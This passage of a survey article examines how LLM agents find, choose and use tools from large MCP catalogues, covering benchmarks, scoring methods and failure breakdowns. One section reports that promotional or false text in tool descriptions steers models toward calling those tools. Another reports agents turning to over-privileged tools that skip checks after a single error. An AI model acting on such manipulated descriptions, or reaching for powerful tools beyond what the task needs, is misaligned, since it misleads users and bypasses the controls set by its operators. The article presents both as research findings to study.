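- To test number, researchers could keep the definitions at 100,000 tokens in total and compare 100 tools of 1,000 tokens each with 1,000 tools of 100 tokens each, with the same essential information about the tools that the tasks need.
- To test tokens, they could keep the same 100 tools and lengthen their definitions with text that adds no useful information.
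- To test similarity, they could keep number and length fixed and replace unrelated distractors with close relatives of the right tool, and then with general-purpose tools that partly do its job.

The tasks would have to be ones that a model cannot solve without tools, unlike the mathematics problems. Software should check the outcome and accept any tool that achieves it, so that good choices are not marked as errors when a larger catalogue contains several suitable tools. Half of the requests should not name the tool, since the models rarely failed when a request named it.

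The test would also need many more tasks than most tests so far have used. If a model succeeds about 90% of the time, a difference of three percentage points reaches twice its standard error only with about 800 tasks in each condition, or fewer if researchers compare results task by task. The strongest models may well lose no more than three points, but a loss that small would still be worth knowing about in a system that handles millions of requests.

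## Do models fail at finding the right tool or at using it?

An agent may fail a task because it never found the right tool, or because it found the tool but misused it. Better search helps only with the first problem, and developers need stronger models or clearer documentation to fix the second.

Many tests cannot separate failures to find the right tool from failures to use it, because they put the right tools in the prompt or check only whether a search returned them. A more useful test makes the agent look for its own tools and then checks whether it completed the task. Checking completion is difficult, and some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in scoring.

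### Scoring tasks that have several solutions

The simplest method compares the agent's calls with a reference solution, as Gorilla did with syntax trees. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it marks an agent wrong for using a different tool that does the job equally well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *MCPAgentBench* by editing tasks and tools by hand until each of the 178 tasks had only one solution. This makes the scoring fair but removes the overlap between tools that makes real catalogues hard for agents.

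The stricter score also requires the agent to make independent calls at the same time. GPT-5 completed 74% of the everyday tasks that needed two independent calls, but its stricter score on them was zero because it made the calls one after the other, which would have given a user the same answer slightly later.

Researchers can instead run the tools and check the outcome, but live services can stop working. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (*StableToolBench*, 2024) retested ToolBench, the collection of web APIs behind ToolLLM, and found that only 44.4% of API calls still worked. Every method they reran scored lower than its published result.

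They replaced the live services with a server that handles each call in up to three steps. It looks for a stored response to the same call, then tries the real API, and if both fail, it has GPT-4 Turbo write a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. It stores every new response so that later agents making the same call get the same reply, which makes scores comparable over time. The simulated responses are less realistic, though. An agent that requests a share price from a simulated service gets a plausible number that may never have been true.

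Guo and colleagues also found that ToolBench's judge, GPT-3.5, passed the agent whenever it decided that a task was unsolvable. In six runs on the same 200 tasks, the judge accepted only 16 to 22 answers as solutions, but the pass rates ranged from 31.5% to 55%. ToolLLaMA's published success rates of about 67% are also ToolBench pass rates, so they may overstate how many requests it solved. StableToolBench keeps only the tasks judged solvable in advance, 765 of the original 1,100, and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

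Newer benchmarks still rely on models as judges, because a model can assess thousands of open-ended answers. But the judge may score a confident or polished answer above a correct one. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to decide whether an agent succeeded, based on the full record of its work and a list of key points. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human reviewers on about 80% of runs by two Claude models. In 45% of the disagreements, the judge accepted the agent's wrong assumption that it had finished the task or had the information it needed. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, scores fell by as much as 13 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

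Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, narrow the judge's job by splitting each correct answer into separate facts, which they call claims. The judge gives each claim 1 if the answer fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. For a task with *m* claims, the score is

coverage = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*,

and the agent passes if this reaches 0.75.

In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, plus the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for first place. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three start dates and the three localities. An agent that reports only one of the tied campaigns would get full marks for the two claims about the paper and at most half marks for the other three, so its coverage would be at most 0.7. It would fail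 even though it had found and called every tool correctly.

Checking one fact at a time should reduce the effect of a judge's taste in style, but the choice of judge still matters a little. The average pass rate of 20 models was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with the Gemini judge and fifth with the Claude judge, so there was no sign of a judge favouring its own company's model.

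### LiveMCPBench, where agents have to search

LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising the day's news and saving it as a PDF. The agent can use 527 tools from 70 MCP servers, but it starts with only a tool that searches this collection and a tool that runs what the search finds. Each search returns the five matches ranked highest by the formula from MCP-Zero.

Mo and colleagues tested 12 models, of which GPT-5 was among the newest. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 completed 71% and GPT-5 completed 53%. The other nine completed between 31% and 48%. Human reviewers then sorted the failures of the two Claude models by cause:

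| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a suitable tool | 50.0% | The agent asks for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the search misses a downloader described as extracting audio tracks |
| The agent wrote a poor query | 13.3% | The agent looks for one tool that both summarises news and makes a PDF |
| The agent called the tool incorrectly | 18.3% | The agent supplies "path name" where the tool expects "path" |
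| Other | 18.3% | A news service times out and the agent gives up |

The search engine and the agent's queries together account for 63% of the failures, which is the strongest published evidence that finding tools is the main problem. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 60 failed runs, and the failure categories correspond to parts of the agent program. No category covers an agent that misreads a result, skips a step or stops too early, so reviewers had to put such failures in categories that didn't fit.

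Returning more than five tools per search also didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of tasks when each search returned one tool and 79% when it returned either five or ten. If the missing tools had ranked just below the top five, returning ten should have let the model complete more tasks. Mo and colleagues conclude that the search method itself is at fault.

However, all 12 models used the same search engine, so the engine cannot explain why one completed 79% of the tasks and another 31%. Some models searched little. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.4 searches and one tool per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged three searches and 2.7 tools. But searching more was not enough, since GPT-5 searched almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and made more calls, yet completed far fewer tasks.

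The 511-tool test in *MM-ToolSandBox* suggests the same. The three strongest models called 81% to 83% of the tools in the reference solutions, slightly fewer than they found. Two strong Claude models had nearly identical results on finding and calling tools but different pass rates, so something else they did must have caused the difference.

### MCP-Atlas, where the right tools are in the prompt

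MCP-Atlas is about ten times larger, with 1,000 tasks on 36 live MCP servers that offer 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task. The agent receives 6 to 37 tools and does not search for them. On average, about four are necessary, and the rest are distractors from similar categories. The requests never name a tool or server, and almost all need at least two servers.

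In the May 2026 results, Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 79.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.2% and GPT-5.5 75.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last of the 20 models with 40.2%. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, listed a top score of 83.6% on its public leaderboard in June.

These scores depend heavily on the rules. In April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* gives earlier scores of 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 43.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By May the same models scored 69.8% and 59.5%. Some of the earlier failures may have happened simply because agents ran out of turns.

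Bandi and colleagues had a language model compare each of about 6,900 failed runs with a reference solution and pick one main cause.

| Main cause | All 20 models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a tool that could not do the job | 9.0% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Called the right tool with wrong arguments | 6.9% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Called no tool | 10.5% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Did not recover from a tool's error | 10.3% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
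| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | 13.9% | 23.4% |
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| Misread a result | 7.6% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Other errors of fact or logic | 9.9% | 17.8% | 13.8% |

The first four causes, which involve the tools directly, make up 36.7% of the failures. Choosing the wrong tool is a small part of that, and it has almost disappeared among the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 209 of the 1,000 tasks, and 1.7% of those failures, or about four tasks, came from choosing the wrong tool. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, failed about 27 tasks for the same reason.

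The other causes of failure shifted too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 36% and 41% of their failed runs, while their successors rarely do. The newer models gather the evidence but then make mistakes when combining it. The abstract of an earlier version of *MCP-Atlas*, written when the top models passed just over half of the tasks, listed inadequate tool usage and task understanding as the main failures. A breakdown of errors therefore describes the models tested at the time and can go out of date within months.

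MCP-Atlas doesn't make agents search for tools, which explains why its results seem to conflict with LiveMCPBench's on finding them. When Shi and colleagues made an agent search for the MCP-Atlas tools in *SING*, the search caused up to 47% of the agent's failures.

### MCP-Bench and the Berkeley leaderboard

Two other well-known benchmarks also put the tools in the prompt. For *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 104 tasks for 28 servers with 250 tools. Each task comes with the servers it needs plus ten distractor servers, which add more than 100 tools. Software checks that each call names a real tool, has valid arguments and runs without an error. Then o4-mini scores the agent's work five times, with the criteria in a different order each time.

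All 20 models named a real tool at least 96% of the time, and the strongest nearly always supplied valid arguments. The models differed much more in planning. GPT-5 scored 0.65 out of 1 for making calls in the order their dependencies require, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.22. Overall scores ranged from 0.43 for Llama to 0.75 for GPT-5. OpenAI made both the top three models and the model that judged them. Shuffling the judge's criteria guards against the effect of their order, but not against bias toward answers written in a familiar style.

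The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mainly tests single calls and short sequences of them. Its fourth version, which recent studies use, includes requests with many candidate functions and with deeply nested arguments, but also easy ones. Yu and colleagues left two of its categories out of their tests because the requests explicitly state which tool to use. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than a quarter of the BFCL requests when it made ordinary calls in the test by Patel and colleagues. This shows room for improvement in using functions, but BFCL does not require a model to search for them in a large catalogue.

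### One failed task, traced

Shi and colleagues describe an MCP-Atlas task in which the user asks for the phase of the moon on a date the agent must work out. The date combines the day and month when the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died with the year she published the book. Shirley Jackson died on 8 August 1965 and published the novel in 1959, so the date is 8 August 1959. The agent has to identify the author, look up both dates, combine them and then call a tool that calculates moon phases.

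The agent searched several times for a tool that gives historical moon phases and once, in general terms, for a way to search Wikipedia. It never searched for a tool that could tell it when the author died, though it needed that date to use any moon-phase tool.

The same task could have failed in other ways:

- If the agent had asked for a tool with authors' biographies and the search had returned nothing suitable, the fault would lie with the search.
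- If the search had returned a suitable tool but the agent had called one that lists only book titles, the fault would be its choice.
- If the agent had worked out the date and sent it as 8/8/1959 to a tool that requires 1959-08-08, the fault would be in the arguments.

The agent failed at planning because it left out a step. A better search engine would not have helped, since the agent never asked the necessary question. The general Wikipedia query makes this slightly less clear, because a Wikipedia tool could probably have supplied the missing date.

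Different benchmarks would also classify this failure differently. Shi and colleagues treat it as a problem with the wording of search queries, and LiveMCPBench has a similar category, so in both it counts as a failure to find the right tool. MCP-Atlas has no such category and would probably attribute the failure to the agent misunderstanding the task or stopping too early. Part of the dispute over whether models fail at finding tools or at using them is about how to classify errors like this one.

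### What a few hundred tools cannot show

The LiveMCPBench test collection has about one tool for every 2,500 published MCP tools, and MCP-Atlas's has about one for every 6,000. Individual companies' catalogues are closer in size to the test collections. PayPal's is about four times the size of LiveMCPBench's, and Alibaba Cloud's is about 44 times the size.

The tools in these benchmarks are also better than usual. Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server listings from one marketplace, dropped those that require an access key, removed poor ones by hand and kept 70. Dropping the servers that require a key probably excluded many services that hold a company's own data. Bandi and colleagues chose servers that were stable and well documented. Real catalogues include abandoned tools with vague descriptions, so the benchmarks probably understate how often a search fails, though nobody can calculate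 by how much.

Researchers sometimes enlarge a catalogue with unrelated tools. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* mixes 232 tools from MCP-Atlas with 1,665 tools from a synthetic shopping benchmark, for a total of 1,897. This reproduces the size of a company's catalogue but not the overlap among its tools. An agent searching a museum's collection is unlikely to confuse a museum tool with a shopping tool.

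The number of tools a task needs can matter as much as the size of the catalogue. Alibaba Cloud's gateway nearly always found the right tool among 3,616. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has only 1,168 tools, but its tasks often need several, and the first 16 search results included every necessary tool for just 62.7% of tasks. If a search finds each tool with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 5, that is 59%. High recall on requests for one tool is therefore weak evidence that a search will find all the tools for a task that needs several.

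### Giving the same agent the right tools

The most direct way to separate failures to find tools from failures to use them is to run the same tasks twice, once with the right tools in the prompt and once with the agent searching for them. The tasks that the agent completes only when given the tools show how much searching hurts performance, while failures that occur even with the right tools have other causes, such as using the tools incorrectly.

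*MCPVerse* (2025) made this comparison by having the model describe the servers it needed and then giving it the five closest matches. Kamiński and colleagues made the comparison on 150 tasks, giving each model first about eight tools that included the right ones, and then the eight tools whose descriptions best matched the task. The table also includes earlier results from Shi and colleagues.

| Source | Model | Tools to search | Success with right tools | Success with search |
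|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPVerse* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 550 | 56.6% | 39.8% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 | 1,168 | 44.0% | 24.0% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | a Qwen model | 1,168 | 54.0% | 30.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MCP-Atlas's own | 65.2% | 45.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,471 | 65.2% | 34.0% |

Having to search for tools lowered these agents' success rates by 17 to 31 percentage points. But even when they had the right tools, they failed 35% to 56% of the tasks. In the first four rows, the agents clearly failed more often at using tools than at finding them. With 7,471 tools the two kinds of failure are nearly equal, at 35 and 31 points, which suggests that finding becomes the larger problem as the catalogue grows.

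The comparison probably overstates how often models fail at using tools. Kamiński and colleagues score an agent by whether it produced the same effects as a recorded successful run. The agent may use any tool on a list of equivalents. Human reviewers who checked one model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the software failed. If half of the Qwen model's failures with the right tools were really successes, it would have failed at using them on about 23% of its tasks, the same as the 23 points it lost to searching.

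How much performance agents lose by having to search is also uncertain. Kamiński and colleagues searched once, using the text of the task, and the agent could not search again in its own words. When the search missed a necessary tool, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded. The scoring rules make this result almost inevitable, because they usually fail an agent that does the job another way. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which also compares search results with a reference set of tools, cautions that agents can sometimes complete a task without all of the tools in the set.

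Kamiński and colleagues also gave MiniMax-M3 all 1,168 tools at once. It completed 36.0% of the 150 tasks, compared with 44.0% when it had only about eight tools. The difference of 12 tasks could be chance, but the comparison bears directly on the dispute over long lists. Searching for 32 tools worked about as well as the full list, at 36.7%.

A better experiment would use current models and let the agent search as often as it likes. Besides testing agents with the right tools provided and with ordinary search, it would test them with a perfect search engine, which returns the right tool whenever the agent's query describes it. The drop in success between having the right tools and using perfect search would show how often agents fail to search for the tools they need. The further drop with ordinary search would show how much the search engine contributes to failures. Repeating the test with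 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tools would show how quickly that contribution grows.

The researchers would also have to confirm that each task still has a working solution. For 104 of the 750 main tasks in DynamicMCPBench, the recorded run failed the task's own scoring when Kamiński and colleagues rechecked it. Without such a check, researchers cannot tell whether a model failed because it could not use its tools or because the task was faulty.

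## Choosing among tools that do the same job

Even a perfect search may return five tools that can all do the task. Developers disagree about whether a model can choose sensibly among them or someone has to organise the catalogue first. The October 2026 census of MCP tools by Tang and colleagues shows how often this choice arises.

### How many tools have a substitute

The census, called MCPacific, contains about 1.3 million tool specifications from servers listed on 17 marketplaces. Tang and colleagues had to sort the tools by function to find out which ones do the same job. About a fifth had no readable description or argument list, which left 1,056,806 to sort.

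They started with 18 broad fields, such as finance and healthcare, adapted from the marketplaces' own categories. Within each field, a language model examined a sample of tools, proposed a way to divide them (for example, by service or by operation) and defined each category. The researchers then tested the division on a second sample. The model revised it if more than 5% of those tools didn't fit or if the expected number of misfits overall was more than 50. They repeated these steps inside each category until the tools in a group performed the same operation on the same kind of resource.

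To limit the cost, the categories were designed using 75,365 tools from 5,000 servers. Software then compared embeddings to place each remaining tool in the closest category, provided that category was clearly ahead of the next one. Otherwise, a language model chose the category, because embeddings separate topics better than operations and are similar for tools such as `create_issue` and `delete_issue`.

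The researchers sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 groups, which they call capabilities. Of these tools, 98.5% share their capability with at least one other tool, and 74.1% with at least 20 others. About a quarter of the capabilities (24.8%) contain a single tool, but together these hold only 1.5% of the tools.

Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, each from a different server. One is called `gmail_send` and another `send_via_gmail`. The projects behind these tools had between 0 and 1,015 stars on GitHub, and their developers had last updated them between 15 and 480 days before the census. There was only one tool for managing a pronunciation dictionary. An agent that needs a capability with only one tool has no fallback, although developers had recently updated 47.5% of the projects behind such tools, compared with 39.3% of projects whose tools all have alternatives.

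The concentration of tools in a few capabilities also varies by field. Each field's five largest capabilities hold 34.6% of its tools in mathematics but 3.3% in software development. A mathematics agent mostly has to choose among similar tools, while a programming agent mostly has to find the right capability among 8,213.

The sorting has errors. A language model judged that 87% of a random sample of 200 tools belonged in their group, and that 85% of pairs from the same group were comparable. It agreed with two of the researchers on about 95% of a smaller set. The errors have little effect on the finding that most tools have substitutes, because a misplaced tool probably has some in the group where it belongs. The figure for single-tool capabilities is less reliable, since one misplaced tool can create a single-tool group or hide one.

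Source code also can't show whether a substitute still works. The census leaves out servers whose code is not public, servers in less common languages, and the 28% of extracted tools that the researchers could not group. It may also miss tools that servers create only while running. Its standard for "comparable" is loose, since two tools that query a database count as substitutes even if they are connected to different companies' sales records and cannot replace each other.

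Overlap matters most when an agent searches an open catalogue, because few developers will connect 18 Gmail servers to one agent. A random sample of 400 of the 110,482 servers that Tang and colleagues analysed would contain 0.07 Gmail-sending tools on average, which helps explain why an earlier random sample of 400 servers contained so few near-duplicates. But a search for "send a Gmail" over the whole collection could return only Gmail-sending tools.

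### What the model has to go on

Before calling an unfamiliar tool, a model can judge it only by its definition and the server's name, and developers often write definitions carelessly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers, collected by March 2025, with the code behind them. It defined 18 kinds of fault and used GPT-4o mini to help find them. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it did not explain what the tool returns. The most common fault, found in 73% of cases, was a tool name that other tools also used. Shared names are fairly harmless if the application adds the server's name, but a wrong parameter meaning leads directly to a bad call.

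The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini groups of five servers that did the same job, and corrected the description of one server in each group. Over 1,000 requests, the model chose the corrected server 72% of the time. The researchers compare this with 20%, the rate for an even split, but they did not measure how often the model chose that server before the correction. Models rarely split their choices evenly, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

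Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how uneven the choices are. Seven models chose among five interchangeable web APIs in each of ten groups, such as weather forecasts and translation. Each request ran five times, so that every API came first in the list once. If *P*ᵢ is the share of requests for which a model picks API *i* out of *K*, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|.

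A model that splits its choices evenly among five equivalent APIs gets a bias score of 0, and one that always picks the same API gets 0.8. A model that picked one API half the time, another 20% of the time and the remaining three 10% each would score 0.3. The seven models tested averaged 0.32. Several favoured the same APIs, and larger models were less biased than smaller ones.

Some of this preference may come from training. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model further on text full of references to one language-detection API, that API's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Where no API stood out, models relied more on the order in which the APIs were listed. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, also found an effect of order. When they gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it made correct calls to the one listed first in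 80.2% of cases and to the other in 13.6%.

They then added text to one description of each pair and showed every pair in both orders. The table gives the number of correct calls to the edited tool for each correct call to the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective function and asks to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
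| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claims over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Describes the tool at greater length | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Combines these, plus a claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Reasoning before choosing did not protect models against this. In a wider comparison of ten models, o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, responded most to the claim that a tool was effective. Its share of correct answers hardly changed, because the tools in each pair were identical. Outside a test, a developer can write a description to attract undeserved calls or to mislead the model about what the tool does.

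Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had noticed that 169 MCP tools named `send_email` take 78 different sets of parameters, and wanted to know whether such details affect the choice. In each comparison, the tools differed in only one feature. The researchers modelled the probability that a model picks tool *i* as

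P(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other, *β* is the strength of the preference for the first version, and *γ*ᵢ is the advantage of the tool's place in the list.

Parameters had the largest effect. Among the clear effects, the median size of *β* was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. In a choice between two tools, with the order balanced, these values correspond to picking the favoured tool 98% and 81% of the time, respectively. For creating an issue on GitHub, the models chose tools with separate fields over tools that packed the same fields into one object in at least 93% of trials.

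*BiasBusters* found parameters to be the least influential feature, but in that study Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the text explaining each parameter, not the parameters' names or arrangement. *BiasBusters* and Li, Qiao and Gao both found that descriptions affect which tool a model chooses. In *BiasBusters*, the best predictor of how often models picked a tool was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Li, Qiao and Gao found that models tend to prefer tools whose descriptions explain the parameters.

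Some of these preferences are sensible. When Li, Qiao and Gao renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, the models picked that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, probably because the new name suggests an internal code instead of an email address. Renaming the field `receiver` left the choice close to even. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person, all five models picked the only tool that had a field for it, even when that tool came second in the list. In Gorilla's test, models from 2023 met a stated requirement only about two-thirds of the time, even with the right documentation. Current models seem able to pick the right near-duplicate when the request and the definitions contain the deciding detail, but otherwise their choice depends on wording, layout and order.

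### Differences that the definitions leave out

An arbitrary choice can be a bad one because the alternatives come from very different projects. Tang and colleagues compared 21,070 capabilities whose tools come from at least two projects. In 60.4% of them, developers had worked on one project within the past 180 days but not on another.

They also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. They compared tools from different projects that did the same job and used the same programming language. In 41% of pairs, one tool was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other. Complexity isn't a measure of quality, since a longer function may handle errors that a shorter one ignores. The researchers measured only the function that receives the call, so a tool that looks simple may pass its work to complicated code elsewhere. Still, a reviewer checking two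 such tools would have very different amounts of code to read.

The evidence on security is thinner. A scanner applied 755 rules to 66,912 tools and raised alerts for 1.6% of them, mostly because the code did not check its input. Tang and colleagues examined ten capabilities closely, and for each one, some tools had alerts and others had none. But they chose those ten to cover every type of alert, so the pattern is weak evidence about capabilities in general. They describe the alerts as potential problems, not confirmed ones.

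None of this information appears in an ordinary tool definition, so a model cannot use it. The model may also fail to detect a poor choice afterwards. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced the results of three kinds of tool with plausible but wrong ones. For each kind of tool, 14 models accepted the wrong result more than a third of the time on average, and for web search they did so 68% of the time. Some models' reasoning included doubts about a result, or even the right answer, but the models still accepted the wrong one.

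Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple remedy for bias. A small model first removes the tools that cannot do the job, and software then picks one of the rest at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the small model kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. The method treats competing providers fairly, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't help a user get the best tool. Among the 18 Gmail tools, it would choose one that had not been updated for 480 days as often as one updated two weeks earlier.

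### Telling the model how powerful a tool is

If tool definitions lack the information an agent needs to choose well, developers could add it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by showing agents each tool's privilege, meaning how much it can read or change. They used 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It has three ordinary tools that go through the personnel system and three more powerful ones, such as a tool that writes directly to the database and skips every check. All six can do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error.

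The researchers added a label to each description, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the labels without being told which tools the benchmark counted as powerful. A person who independently rated a sample agreed with 82% of the classes.

With privilege labels, models were less likely to call a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3.5-397B's rate fell the most, from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 1.5%, showed no measurable change. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not help any model, and raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. Models therefore responded to the content of the privilege labels and not just to the extra text.

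But the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Many agents tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then called a powerful one, although a second try at any ordinary tool would have worked. The table shows how often six of the eight models finished the job without a powerful tool. The instruction was to use the least powerful tool that could do the job and to retry after a failure.

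| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels and the instruction together worked best for four of these models, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the instruction alone. Claude's figures were low because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the job undone. The researchers ran scenarios without failures on only three small models. In those scenarios, the two Qwen models called a powerful tool 6% to 8% of the time. Most of the problem for those two is therefore how they respond to an error, and they can't learn from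 a tool's label that they should try again.

Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy way to supplement access controls, which stop an agent from using a tool even if it tries to. Labels can still help when some are wrong: two small models kept most of the improvement when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. That tolerance doesn't extend to deliberately false labels, so someone other than the tool's developer has to supply the labels. MCP already lets servers attach hints about a tool's effects, but Parkinson and colleagues found no test of whether agents use them.

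### Grouping the candidates by function

Tang and colleagues also tested whether their categories help an agent. They ran 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, the benchmark that gives agents the tools they need along with some distractors, once with the usual flat list, which averaged 15 tools, and once with the same tools arranged under the categories. In the second condition, the model started with the broadest categories, opened those that looked relevant, and then chose a complete set of tools for the task. GPT-5.4 judged the results.

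| Model | Tools available | Passed with flat list | Passed with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | the task's own | 61% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | the task's own | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | the task's own | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | the task's own | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 more | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 more | 54% | 66% |

All four models did better with grouped tools than with a flat list, by 1 to 9 points. The 12-point gain that Tang and colleagues emphasise comes from one model with 50 extra tools, and the same model gained nothing with 30. With the flat list, that model passed more tasks with 30 extra tools than with none, so chance alone can probably shift these results by several tasks. Across the four models, grouping added 20 passes in 400 attempts, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

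Besides changing the layout, the grouped version required the model to discard irrelevant categories and settle on a set of tools before it started work. This planning might have helped with a flat list too. Researchers could separate the effect of planning from that of grouping by asking a model with the flat list to write the same kind of plan.

The extra tools were random, so few of them would have done the same job as the right ones. The test therefore measured whether categories help a model ignore irrelevant tools, not whether they help it choose between two Gmail tools. Categories group such tools together, but the model still has to pick one using their definitions. A better test would fill each list with tools that do the same job, some abandoned or faulty, and compare how often the model picked a good one with and without information about upkeep and reliability.

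Grouping also adds requests to the model, one for each step through the categories. The comparison reports success rates but not the tokens or time these requests use. *GatewayBench* describes the same trade-off in MCP gateways, which connect an agent to many servers through one address. Gateways that group tools by server hide irrelevant tools, but the agent must work out where to look.

### Who maintains the groups

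Someone has to maintain any grouping of tools. Adding a tool to MCPacific's existing categories is easy, because software can usually place it by comparing embeddings, but revising the categories is harder. People review the tools that don't fit, 200 at a time, and can add new capabilities, but the procedure never merges, moves or deletes an existing category. This keeps earlier results valid and also leaves earlier mistakes uncorrected. Tang and colleagues describe their data as a snapshot and plan to repeat the census.

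The marketplaces don't seem well suited to this task because they sort servers rather than individual tools, and only into broad categories such as communication. Each also lists only part of what is available. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that 41.9% of valid projects appeared in more than one marketplace, but only 6.9% appeared in four or more.

Whoever groups the tools also has to record more than what each one does. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Language to Action* that a server can match a task's description and still be useless because it needs a different programming language or operating environment. They built a dataset that links 4,800 software development tasks to ranked lists of suitable servers, drawn from a pool of 5,642, and trained a recommender that takes these constraints into account. Their rankings, like the census categories, would need regular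 updates as servers come and go.

Another problem is that two tools with the same name can belong to different owners. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes a shared registry that would record each tool's server, package version and a digital fingerprint of its content. The registry would keep the server's own description separate from what the network has verified. These records would establish who published a tool, but not whether it works well. Faghih and colleagues suggest judging that from records of how tools have behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or by agreement among many agents. They did not build such a system.

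A company with its own catalogue has an easier task, because its staff can choose one tool for sending email and leave the others out. The model then doesn't have to choose, but someone has to notice when that tool is no longer the right one.

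## What happens when a tool changes

Developers keep changing their tools after a model or a company has started using them. The usual solution is to give the model the current definition each time it needs a tool. In the two cases that Patil and colleagues tried, editing the documentation was enough to make Gorilla change its call. More recent experiments suggest that a current definition is necessary but often not enough. An edited definition can lead a model to do a task in a worse way, and a model that has used the old version of a tool often repeats its old call even when the new definition is in its prompt.

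### How often tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the remote servers of 1,869 projects on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, once a week for three months. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute this mainly to deployment failures caused by incompatible updates, although abandoned servers could return the same errors.

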